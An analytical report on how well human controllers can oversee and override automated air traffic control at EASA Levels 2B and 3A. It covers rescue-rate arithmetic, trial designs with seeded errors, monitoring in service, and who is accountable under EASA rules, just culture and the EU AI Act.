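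Even a simple warning changes how useful the controller's override is. Suppose that in 1,000,000 decisions the machine makes 1,000 errors, and that the controller would correct 500 of them but also override 1,000 correct decisions. If every override triggers a warning, two in three warnings will be justified, and controllers will learn to respect them. If they then withdraw 80 per cent of their bad overrides and 40 per cent of their good ones, 900 errors remain, compared with 1,500 without the warning and 1,000 if the controller could not override at all.

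| | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without warnings | 500 | 1,000 | 500 more bad outcomes |
| With warnings | 300 | 200 | 100 fewer bad outcomes |

The figures are invented, but they show why EASA's objective is reasonable and why it makes the controller a weaker safeguard. The sector becomes safer overall, but the controller catches 30 per cent of the machine's errors instead of 50. A trial that measured the catch rate with the warnings switched off would overstate the protection the controller provides in service.

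A provider can limit the damage by basing the warning on data the system did not use for its decision. If the warning function took A's speed from radar, it would calculate the real gaps and warn about the machine's right turn but not the controller's left turn.

The evidence from CODA does not establish how well such a team would separate aircraft. Veyrié and colleagues write that their design should not be considered a mature Level 2B system, and it excludes the decisions for which a controller and a machine would most need a way to resolve disagreements.

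### Remote and delegated oversight at Level 3A

The two forms of oversight reported for Proposed Issue 03 would fit the Level 3 operations EASA envisages, in which the end user is remote or absent. They are remote oversight, in which a person safeguards the system from another location, and delegated oversight, in which a separate system does the monitoring instead of a person.

Distance matters little in en-route control, where the controller already works far from the aircraft. The important change would be in how much one person oversees. Suppose one controller oversees six 3A sectors, each producing one alert an hour, and each alert takes five minutes to handle. The controller is busy for half the hour, and by the queueing formula used earlier, an alert waits an average of two and a half minutes before the controller looks at it. A controller who needs a minute to understand the traffic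 already required two and a half minutes' warning, so the alert would now have to come five minutes ahead, and earlier still to allow for longer-than-average waits. At two alerts an hour from each sector, the work fills the whole hour and the queue grows without limit.

Alerts are also likely to come together, because a line of thunderstorms or a faulty data feed can affect all six sectors at once. The remote controller would then have to choose which sectors to leave to the machine. A provider could keep other controllers on standby, but each would start with even less knowledge of the traffic.

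Delegating oversight to a monitoring system avoids the queue. The system can check every instruction in a fraction of a second, doesn't tire, and can act when a human wouldn't have time to. Airborne collision-avoidance equipment already has a role like this on a smaller scale.

A monitor for the whole sector would act more often, and its own mistakes would matter. Suppose the main system makes one wrong decision in 10,000 and the monitor stops 99 per cent of those errors. If the monitor also blocks one right decision in 10,000, it blocks about as many right decisions as wrong ones. In a sector with 180 decisions an hour, it would block a right decision about once every 56 hours. Some of these interventions would only delay a shortcut, but others would leave a conflict unresolved or move an aircraft off its planned path and into a second conflict, as happened in NASA's 2010 simulation.

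Like a 3A alert, the monitor also needs its own source of data, or it will approve the right turn for aircraft B.

The controller's authority under delegated oversight depends on what the monitor does when it finds an error. If it alerts a controller who can still act, the usual limits on the controller's time and knowledge apply. If it corrects the error itself, the final decision is automated, and the controller can at most change the arrangement afterwards or withdraw the system from service. This second design may be safer than relying on a human with 20 seconds to act, but the safety case should then attribute that protection to the monitor rather than the controller.

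### Effects on the four checks

The table compares each arrangement with a basic 2B system that resolves all conflicts and sends each instruction immediately, while one controller watches. The entries are judgements based on the evidence and calculations above, and a trial of a particular design could change them.

| Arrangement | Time | Noticing | Judging | Taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Eases: a wrong instruction waits for approval | Eases: each proposal needs an answer | Unclear: approval may become a reflex | Eases: the controller's pace limits the traffic |
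| Exception with a veto window | Eases if the window is longer than a check and the machine decides early | Eases if each instruction prompts the controller | Little change | Little change |
| Allocation by flight | Worsens for flights returned late | Eases for the controller's own flights, not for the machine's | Eases through continued practice, but mixed pairs are harder | Eases if total traffic stays within the manual limit |
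| Adaptive automation | Eases at peaks if the relief outweighs the monitoring | Worsens at peaks, when the machine holds most | Unclear | Eases if quiet periods preserve skill; worsens if peaks exceed the manual limit |
| Teaming at 2B | Worsens if warnings and negotiation use up the spare time | Eases if the display marks the machine's changes | Eases with independent data; worsens with shared data | Little change |
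| Remote oversight at 3A | Worsens: alerts wait in a queue | Worsens: the controller depends on the alert | Worsens: the controller knows less about each sector | Worsens: several sectors may fail together |
| Delegated oversight at 3A | Eases for the monitor; may leave the controller none | Eases for errors in data the monitor does not share | Depends on the monitor's rate of false interventions | Worsens: no controller is following the traffic |

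## Measuring in a trial what the override is worth

A trial can replace such judgements with figures by counting how many of the machine's bad decisions the controller overrides early enough to preserve the separation minimum, and how many of its sound decisions the controller overrides.

### Combining the checks into one estimate

In a trial, the checks on time and taking over produce a single result, which is whether the new instruction takes effect soon enough. The rescue rate is therefore the chance that the controller notices a bad decision, multiplied by the chance that they judge it correctly once they have noticed it and the chance that they act in time once they have judged it correctly. If each chance is 0.8, which looks respectable on its own, the controller notices 100 of 125 bad decisions, recognises 80 of those as wrong and corrects 64 in time, so the rescue rate is about half.

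A provider would overstate the rescue rate if it measured the last chance, that a correction arrives in time, separately by pointing out errors to controllers and timing their corrections. Those controllers have all the available time to correct the error, whereas a controller who finds an error unaided has already used some of it. If 95 per cent of the prompted corrections arrive in time, the product rises to 0.61, and the provider claims ten more rescues per 100 errors than its controllers would achieve.

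The rescue rate covers only the benefit. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the harm done by needless overrides counts against it. Take 10,000 decisions, of which 10 are bad, and suppose the controller rescues half of the bad ones and overrides 1 per cent of the sound ones. That gives 5 rescues and about 100 needless interventions. The override helps only if a needless intervention does, on average, less than a twentieth of the harm that a rescue prevents. In general, the condition is

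*c* / *p* < *BR* / (*Gf*)

where *c* is the average harm a needless override causes, *p* the average harm a rescue prevents, *B* and *G* the numbers of bad and sound decisions, *R* the rescue rate and *f* the share of sound decisions the controller overrides. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a 2B or 3A system.

Most needless overrides probably cost a little fuel, but a few could be dangerous. If 1 in 50 causes as much harm as a rescue prevents and the rest cause none, the 100 needless overrides cancel out 2 of the 5 rescues. At 1 in 10, they do twice as much harm as the 5 rescues prevent. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how software that applies standard manoeuvres can resolve one conflict but create a more severe one further along the route. A controller who turns an aircraft in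 a hurry runs the same risk.

### Evidence on overrides from other fields

*EduPanel* (2026) found that experts checking an AI system that rates teaching videos disagreed with 44 per cent of the errors researchers had planted and 10 per cent of the system's correct outputs. At those rates, a controller would make 4 or 5 rescues and about 1,000 needless interventions in 10,000 decisions, and the limit would fall from a twentieth to less than a two-hundredth. Controllers would probably intervene less readily than these experts disagreed, because each intervention means another message to a pilot.

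People working with a highly accurate AI system often do worse than the system alone, according to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*. The article cites studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching. It suggests this is because people want to contribute something, underestimate the system's accuracy and trust human judgement more.

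Real bail decisions show a similar pattern. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, so an average can hide a few people whose overrides are valuable.

People can fail to override the decisions that most need it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

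None of these people had to override a machine that was already acting. At Level 2B the machine's decision stands unless the controller takes the effort to change it, which should reduce needless overrides but also those that correct the machine's mistakes. The findings are a reason to measure both rates, but they don't provide an estimate of either.

### Designing a trial with seeded errors

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists, which might cover whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained, with experiments that test whether overseers detect and override bad outputs. Checklists take little effort but can pass oversight that doesn't work. Experiments need specialist staff, and their results may not carry over to another setting. Langer and colleagues suggest combining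 the two, with an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. A checklist would leave doubt in a safety case that relies on the controller to catch errors, so that case needs an experiment.

The experiment needs seeded errors, which are wrong machine decisions that the researchers plant in simulated traffic. They should be plausible, so the best source is the system's own failures during development. The wrong turn for aircraft B, caused by a false speed for A, would be a good candidate, but almost anyone would catch an instruction to descend into a mountain. A provider that seeds mostly large errors will make the override look more effective than it is, because large errors are easier to catch. In the *EduPanel* experiment, experts caught 29 per cent of planted errors that were 2 points off on the rating scale and 55 per cent of those that were 4 points off.

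The trial should also include sound decisions by the automation that look odd, such as a right turn that is correct because a storm lies to the left. Otherwise a controller could score well by overriding everything unusual.

Controllers should know that the trial may include machine errors, but not how many or when. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined 35 flight-simulator studies of rare events. Pilots missed 50 per cent of truly surprising events outside the window, such as a problem on the last landing of an otherwise trouble-free series. They missed 23 per cent of merely unexpected events, such as a failure that followed an earlier failure of a different system. A controller's first seeded error may therefore be the only real surprise, so the trial should report first errors separately. Some sessions should contain no errors,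 so that controllers can't just wait for the next one.

Sessions should last as long as real periods of duty. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study in which airport baggage screeners under high workload began to detect fewer planted threats after ten minutes. Their detection rate fell by 2 per cent at first and then faster as the shift went on. A half-hour exercise could miss most of a decline like this. Sessions should also include traffic peaks, radio calls, coordination with neighbouring sectors and, at Level 2B, the controller's share of the conflicts.

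Finally, the trial needs comparisons using the same traffic:

- Controllers working without the machine show whether the new arrangement is safer than the present one.
- The machine working without a controller shows how much harm its errors do when nobody intervenes, and so what the override adds.

A provider that runs only the first comparison could credit the controller with an improvement that came entirely from the machine. The second comparison is also cheap, because a simulator can run it overnight without staff. It has to include the same seeded errors as the first.

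### How many seeded errors are enough

If controllers catch all 60 errors seeded in a trial, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Controllers who miss 5 per cent of errors would catch all 60 about one time in 20. The rule of three estimates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of errors, provided none are missed. To show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, a provider would therefore need about 300 errors without a miss.

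A middling result is less precise. If controllers rescue 30 of the 60, the true rate could plausibly lie between 37 and 63 per cent. Even that range assumes 60 independent cases. Twelve controllers who face five errors each provide less information than 60 who face one each, because a controller's watchfulness is likely to affect all five results. If results from the same controller have a correlation of 0.2, the 60 errors provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the range widens to 33 to 67 per cent.

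The rate of needless overrides is easier to measure, because sound decisions are plentiful. At 180 decisions an hour, 56 hours of simulation provide 10,000 sound decisions, whereas seeding one error in each four-hour session would take 240 hours to produce 60 errors.

A provider should count complete rescues instead of testing the three checks separately and multiplying their lowest plausible pass rates. If controllers pass each check 60 times out of 60, the lowest plausible pass rate for each is 95 per cent, but multiplying the three gives only 86 per cent. Sixty complete rescues out of 60 would support a lower limit of 95 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining probabilities in this way compounds the pessimism. The separate checks still help show where a rescue failed.

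Cautious limits can also mislead in the other direction. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that choosing an upper limit to be conservative may lead to a worse choice when the figure is used in a later decision. Suppose the machine makes no errors in 3,000 test decisions. The rule of three allows an error rate of up to 1 in 1,000, and a provider that uses this figure will find the override worth having if a needless override does less than a twentieth of the harm a rescue prevents. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a needless override must do less than a two-hundredth of that harm, so the cautious figure has made the override look ten times as valuable. Winkler and colleagues recommend a realistic estimate based on all the available information, which here would include the system's record in development.

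### How Project Bluebird tests AI agents

The most realistic published tests of AI in en-route control measure how well the AI performs, not how much the controller's override adds. They come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents with exams adapted from NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers, which follows the British regulator's requirements.

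Each agent could practise on about 30 exercises in a simulated training sector. It then took three 30-minute exam exercises that the researchers had held back. An instructor watched each run, graded the agent on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A certified assessor then used the reports to decide whether each competency was satisfactory. The test did not cover radio communication or human factors, which are also part of the course.

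The researchers tested two prototypes. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials, while Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient flight paths.

| Agent and test date | Judged satisfactory | Judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

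Trainees need a satisfactory grade in every competency, so neither agent passed. Hawk improved after its developers used the assessors' comments to make it detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

Both agents failed on safety even though the assessors reported no losses of separation. The course teaches trainees to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. For example, a controller might stop a climbing aircraft 1,000 feet below another until their paths have diverged. The assessors noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation.

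If an override trial defines a bad decision only as one that causes a loss of separation, Hawk's six failures would count as sound decisions, and a controller who corrected them would appear to have intervened needlessly. Instructors should therefore classify the machine's decisions without knowing which ones the controller overrode.

Their classifications will not always agree. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.64, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. That is far better than chance, and they were about as consistent in grading agents as trainees. Several instructors should still review any decision that could change a trial's result.

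The exam is also too short to find rare errors. At the 180 decisions an hour used in earlier examples, three half-hour runs would contain 270 decisions. Even if all of them kept the aircraft apart, the rate of decisions that cause a loss of separation could still be as high as 1 in 90, by the rule of three.

Bluebird's simulator could still host a trial of the override. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes how controllers and AI agents can work in the same simulation at once, with adjustable traffic density, conflict geometry and weather. The simulator calculates performance measures automatically during a run, and the researchers use them alongside assessment by people. A provider would have to add the seeded errors and give the controller the power to override.

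### Why a better machine is harder to check

As the machine improves, it makes fewer errors, so a provider has to wait longer to see how controllers respond to them. The table assumes 180 decisions an hour, a rescue rate of 50 per cent and a needless override rate of 1 per cent.

| Machine's error rate | Hours of traffic to see 60 natural errors | Most harm a needless override may do, relative to a rescue |
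|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 33 | 1/2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 333 | 1/20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,333 | 1/200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,333 | 1/2,000 |

Seeding errors removes the wait but makes them more common than they will be in service. A controller who gets one seeded error every four hours sees errors 14 times as often as one working with a real machine that makes one every 56 hours. People detect rare targets less reliably than common ones, so the trial will probably overstate the rescue rate. A provider could estimate the size of the overstatement by giving one group of controllers an error every hour, another every four hours and a third every twelve. If the rescue rate falls as errors become rarer, it will probably be lower still in service.

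The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. Developers tend to find and remove the obvious faults first, leaving the ones that look like good decisions. In a trial of the latest version of the system, seeded errors copied from an early version could therefore be easier to catch than the real ones that remain.

The last column does not prove that the override becomes worthless, because controllers may override fewer sound decisions as they learn to trust the machine. If *f* falls as fast as the error rate, the limit on harm stays the same. But that trust can also lower the rescue rate.

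### What the usual measures leave out

Trials of controller tools commonly measure workload, acceptance and the controllers' opinions. Workload can fall because the machine has taken over work or because the controller has stopped checking the machine. An acceptance rate doesn't distinguish good judgement from habit. Controllers can also lose track of traffic without realising it, so their opinions may not reveal the problem. Even CODA's finding of fewer conflicts at peaks reflects the combined performance of controller and machine, so it doesn't show whether the controller corrected any of the machine's mistakes.

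A provider could get good results on all three of these measures even if its controllers never corrected an error. The measures are still useful for other decisions, because a display that controllers dislike or that overloads them needs redesigning whatever the rescue rate.

### What to record in service

Carvell and colleagues know of no system in operation that automates controllers' decisions, so a provider would have no service record to compare with its trial and would have to build one from the first day. Gaube and colleagues' example for air traffic control includes logs of accepted and rejected recommendations, tools to replay incidents, and records of intermediate steps such as the wind estimate behind a predicted path. A provider can use such records to track how the override performs over time.

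The simplest measure is the override rate, reported separately for light and heavy traffic. A fall from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent may mean that the machine has improved or that controllers have stopped checking, so it can justify an investigation, but the rate alone cannot identify the cause.

The outcome of each override is more informative. Suppose a sector operates for 5,000 hours a year at 180 decisions an hour, and the machine gets one decision in 10,000 wrong. If the controllers correct half of these errors and override 1 per cent of the sound decisions, they will correct 45 errors a year and override about 9,000 sound decisions. A reviewer who examined 200 overrides by hand would expect to find only one that corrected an error.

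A simulator could examine every override by running the traffic forward as if the controller had left the machine's instruction in place. Kent and colleagues' prototype agent, Mallard, already does something similar before it acts, testing each plan against variations in wind, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without communication, though it has not yet been fully evaluated. The simulator would need recorded radar data to review overrides, because the machine's own figures may contain the error that the controller corrected.

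Overrides don't reveal the errors that controllers missed. To find those, the provider has to replay a sample of the decisions nobody overrode and trace every loss of separation, conflict alert and resolution advisory back to the instructions that preceded it.

The provider should also record how long the controller took to send a correction after the error became visible on the display, and how much time was left. As in the simulator, a growing delay suggests that controllers are checking less often. The measurements cover only corrected errors, so they will look better than they should if the slowest cases end with no correction.

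### Repeating the seeded tests

Many airports run regular seeded tests of their security screeners. Software inserts images of weapons or bombs into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 per cent of them, and records whether the screener reacts. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Screeners who did better on these tests were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through.

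But the screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, so the scores overstated their performance. Average scores also rose over time, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. Once scores approached 90 per cent, the tests became worse at telling screeners apart. The system also couldn't measure false alarms properly. Tests of controllers would need fresh errors, so that controllers can't learn to recognise them, and sound decisions, to measure needless overrides.

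An air traffic control centre should adapt this method by running the seeded tests in a simulator. A screener who reacts to a false image only has to look at the bag again, but a controller who saw a false turn on the live display might send a real instruction to correct it.

The results also reveal little about individual controllers. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a score just reliable enough for a first indication, and that decisions with consequences for the screener needed more. At one seeded error every four hours, 100 errors would take a controller 400 hours in the simulator. The provider should pool the results to judge the system and how people work with it, and not use them to rank controllers.

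Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests. Once a year, and after any update that changes the machine's decisions or display, would be a reasonable start. The provider should state beforehand which result would change the safety case. Suppose the safety case is based on controllers rescuing half of the machine's errors, and they rescue 20 out of 60 in the next test. The true rate then plausibly lies between about 22 and 46 per cent. The provider can no longer claim half, and has to reduce the traffic, change the design or make up the shortfall with other safeguards.

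## Deciding who answers for a decision the machine made

If controllers correct half of the machine's errors, an employer, an investigator or a court will ask after an incident who answers for the rest. A person is *responsible* for a task if it is theirs to do, *accountable* if they have to explain the outcome and accept the consequences, and *liable* if the law can punish them or make them pay. A controller can be accountable for a loss of separation without being liable for it. People who write about AI in aviation often use the three words interchangeably.

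### EASA's answer at each level

EASA writes in Issue 02 that the end user at Level 2 "consistently remains accountable for the operations". It considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice, because the end user keeps full oversight and can override the system at any time. At Level 3 the system has full authority, and EASA expects this transfer of authority to affect who is accountable, a question it left to later guidance.

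En-route controllers are now accountable for the instructions they choose and send. Under the same rule at Level 2B, they would also be accountable for instructions the machine chose and sent. In EASA's table of levels, the end user's authority falls to "partial" at 2B, but their accountability remains full.

The provider can then increase the number of errors controllers answer for without consulting them. In the earlier sector, where the machine makes 90 errors a year, controllers catch half and miss 45. If the provider doubles the traffic, the errors double to 180, and the busier controllers catch only 20 per cent. They now miss 144 a year and remain accountable for all of them, although the provider's decision caused the increase.

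EASA also deals with only part of accountability. Issue 02 asks applicants for an ethics-based assessment and suggests questions from an EU expert group. EASA's own objectives cover the questions on auditing and risk management, but EASA leaves others to European or national authorities, including whether outsiders should check an organisation's accountability measures. A provider could therefore meet EASA's objectives without settling who would answer to a court or a passenger's family.

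Proposed Issue 03 does not seem to supply the missing scheme for Level 3, though the full 239-page document may say more. EASA did not mention accountability when it announced the document in June 2026, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* does not report who answers for the AI at that level. In September, EASA suggested that aviation authorities ask applicants "Who remains responsible for the decision or action" under advanced automation, but did not answer the question itself. If EASA now considers the human only "predominantly" responsible at 2B, as the blog post reports, that would leave room for shared responsibility, which Issue 02 does not mention.

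### When the last word attracts the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of a system the operator had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the moral and legal force of a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

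One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A control room light had led them to believe that a valve was closed, but the light showed only that the command to close it had been sent. The valve was stuck open. A 2B display could similarly mislead a controller by showing a gap between aircraft predicted from a false speed. After a loss of separation, the record would show that the controller had the information on screen, had the right to intervene and did nothing.

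In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a human is watching it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

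Air traffic control already has part of this arrangement, since a provider must assess the safety of a change and the competent authority must approve it. But that review addresses Green's objection only if it includes measurements of the override. If a provider obtains a lower software assurance level by citing the controller's right to intervene, the override has legitimised the system in the way Green describes.

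Neither argument shows that operators are always powerless. A controller who sees aircraft B turn the wrong way eight minutes before the crossing, understands the danger and does nothing has real control over the outcome. Elish's objection becomes stronger as the controller has less time to act and more traffic to handle, and a provider can measure both.

### Naming a person and protecting staff

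Supporters of giving a human the last word reply that otherwise nobody may answer for the decision. IFATCA itself warns of "accountability gaps" in systems that use machine learning, for example when an outside vendor supplies the algorithm and it is hard to establish who is responsible for its correctness. If one named person has to answer, the provider and the vendor can't simply blame each other, and the organisation has a reason to pay attention before anything goes wrong.

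This is a good argument for naming someone, but not necessarily the controller. In the experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, holding pilots accountable did not significantly reduce their errors. EU rules already require each air traffic service provider to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that its activities can be funded and carried out properly. That manager can reduce traffic, order a longer veto window or postpone the system, which a controller cannot do mid-shift. Courts can also hold managers responsible. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the Zurich centre's operator, three of them managers, over the Überlingen collision.

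The other reply is that aviation already protects staff from unfair blame through "just culture". EU Regulation 376/2014, on incident reporting, defines this as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The aim is to encourage people to report mistakes so that others can learn from them. Each organisation must consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules for applying the principle.

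Just culture addresses much of Elish's objection inside the workplace, but less of it outside. The regulation leaves national criminal law in place, so a prosecutor may still bring charges after an accident. It also doesn't settle who compensates the victims. IFATCA points out that the controller will still feel liable even if investigators trace an accident to the programmers.

The line between an honest mistake and gross negligence is also harder to draw at Level 2B, where a controller's error may be missing a dangerous instruction from the machine rather than sending one. The controller may have been checking another instruction at the time. Investigators of human error sometimes ask whether a similarly trained colleague would have done the same in that situation, and a trial with seeded errors gives them evidence for an answer. If controllers in the trial missed 40 out of 60 comparable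 errors, it is hard to call missing another one gross negligence.

Controllers can't report errors they never noticed, so the provider also needs automatic records of response times and gaze. These records would document each controller's lapses in detail. According to *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026), the pilots' associations oppose using safety data for discipline or performance surveillance without explicit, collective consent. They also call for strict safeguards on eye tracking and similar monitoring. A provider could write these limits into its just culture rules before it starts recording.

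### What controllers and pilots want

IFATCA's policy is that AI should serve only as decision support and "shall not replace the decision" of the controller, which rules out Level 2B. IFATCA also wants the controller's responsibility reduced in proportion to how much is automated and how little the controller can intervene. This second rule is effectively a fallback for places where the first has not been followed.

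According to de Vos, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots in Europe, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) jointly hold that pilots, controllers and engineers who are accountable for outcomes must have matching authority, control and understanding. They say AI should offer options, not directives, and a pilot must always be able to override it. They also consider "black box" AI, whose reasoning nobody can examine or reconstruct, incompatible with civil aviation.

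At Level 2B, EASA accepts that a human can have partial authority and still be fully accountable. The pilots and IFATCA both reject this. The pilots want the human to keep enough authority to justify full accountability. IFATCA would prefer that too, but if a provider automates anyway, it wants the controller to bear less responsibility.

A sliding scale gives the provider a reason to keep the controller's job feasible. In the sector where missed errors rose from 45 to 144 a year, the controllers' ability to intervene fell, so the provider would answer for a larger share. But the scale is hard to apply. A court can divide compensation 30 to 70, but it can't find someone 30 per cent guilty of a crime, and a regulator can't partly suspend a licence. The ability to intervene also varies from one error to the next. A controller who catches half of all errors may catch nearly all of those with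 eight minutes left and almost none of those with 20 seconds left, so an average would assign the controller too little responsibility for missing the first kind and too much for missing the second.

Two older IFATCA rules are easier to apply: controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not check, or for a loss of separation caused by an automated system's resolution advisory. The first rule would cover the false speed for aircraft A if the display showed no other speed. If the display also showed the speed from radar, a lawyer could argue that the controller was able to check. A better display would then make the controller easier to blame, even if they had no time to read it. The second rule fits cockpit collision-avoidance equipment, whose advisories already take precedence over the controller's instructions, but whether it covers an ordinary instruction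 from a 2B system is less clear.

IFATCA also wants controllers to be free not to use an AI tool until liability for it is settled. That freedom means little once a provider has raised traffic levels because of the tool. If a sector holds 36 aircraft and a controller can separate only 18 without it, a controller who refuses the tool must also refuse half the traffic.

IFATCA, drawing on earlier legal research, proposes four steps for allocating liability: identify what people and machines are each responsible for, set the expected performance for each task, distinguish types of error, and specify the sanctions or incentives for each. For an override, the second step is the one most often missing, and a measured rescue rate would supply the expected performance.

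IFATCA also asks whether liability will move from operators to the organisations that make and deploy the technology. A court would then ask whether the product was defective instead of whether the controller was negligent, and would look at different evidence. EU law is moving partly in this direction with a new product liability directive, which counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured passenger could therefore claim against the maker of a defective system without proving negligence.

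### How EU law treats human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists five things the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Each is difficult to do in a 2B sector.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Difficulty for an en-route controller at Level 2B |
|---|---|
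| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | A false speed can make a wrong turn look routine |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | In experiments, training about this bias reduced errors of commission but not omission |
| Interpret its output correctly | The controller has to know which conflict a turn is meant to solve |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | The pilot may already have the instruction, so the controller has to replace it |
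| Interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state | The aircraft keep flying, and there may be too many to handle manually |

The wording on automation bias refers in particular to systems that give information or recommendations for a human decision, which is closer to Level 1 than to 2B. Being aware of a bias also does not remove it. EASA goes further in Issue 02, where it treats any system that could create over-reliance as unacceptable. Reliance is acceptable if the end user can still perform oversight, and EASA wants tests to verify that they can, which demands more of a 2B applicant than a warning in the training manual.

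The Act's lawmakers also had in mind built-in constraints that a system cannot override, and guidance to the overseer on whether, when and how to intervene. According to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, they attached the words "where appropriate" to both, which suggests they did not mean to require them for every high-risk system. A 2B design that could block a controller's correction would be hard to reconcile with the built-in constraints.

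Article 14 covers how developers build a system, not who is to blame after a failure. A separate article requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Article 14 does not bind the maker of an air traffic control system directly. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives transport as an example of critical infrastructure where AI can be high-risk, but the Act's own list includes road traffic but not air traffic. For aviation, Article 108 instead amends the Basic Regulation, the main EU law on aviation safety. When the Commission adopts rules under that law for AI safety components in aircraft, air traffic management or drones, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 14. This keeps certification and enforcement with the aviation authorities.

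The phrase "take into account" allows aviation rules to adapt the Act's requirements. A rule could replace the stop button with a controlled reduction in traffic, which makes more sense in a full sector. But Article 108 refers only to the part of the Act that sets requirements for systems, and the duty to assign and support competent overseers is in another part. For air traffic control, that duty has to come from aviation's own rules on training, staffing and safety management.

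Delegated oversight at Level 3 could test how far the adaptation may go. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA designed both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy Article 14. But Article 14 calls for oversight by natural persons, and delegated oversight relies on a monitoring system. EASA would need to show that a person still oversees the arrangement effectively, or rely on the freedom Article 108 allows.

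The European Commission had expected the high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither date on its own gives a control centre new duties, because those duties depend on aviation rules that do not exist yet, including the ones planned for EASA's second proposal.

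### A bad instruction with 20 seconds to correct it

Suppose a 2B system uses a false speed and turns one aircraft towards another at the same level. The turn appears on the controller's display 98 seconds before the two aircraft would come within 5 miles of each other. On the earlier time budget, sending a correction and completing a normal 1,000-foot descent take 78 seconds. The controller therefore has 20 seconds to see the turn, recognise it as wrong and choose the descent.

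The controller is checking another of the machine's instructions when the turn appears, and starts the correction 12 seconds too late. The aircraft has descended only 800 feet when the horizontal distance falls below the minimum, so separation is lost, though nobody is hurt.

| View | Who answers |
|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | The controller stays accountable for the operation; other authorities deal with questions outside EASA's remit |
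| Elish | The controller is likely to take the blame, but it belongs largely with those who designed and deployed the system |
| Green | The organisations that introduced and approved the arrangement, unless they had evidence that controllers could oversee it |
| Just culture | The controller explains what happened and escapes punishment, unless there was gross negligence or worse |
| IFATCA | The system should not have sent the instruction; the controller's share shrinks with the ability to intervene |
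| ECA and IFALPA, as reported by de Vos | The controller should answer only with control and understanding to match, which 20 seconds hardly allows |
| AI Act, through future aviation rules | Article 14 would test whether people could oversee the design effectively, not whether this controller was at fault |

Several of these answers are compatible. The controller can be accountable in EASA's sense, explain the 12 seconds to an investigator, and go unpunished under just culture rules, while the provider pays any compensation. The disagreement is about whether to start with the controller's accountability when someone else determined how much time the controller had.

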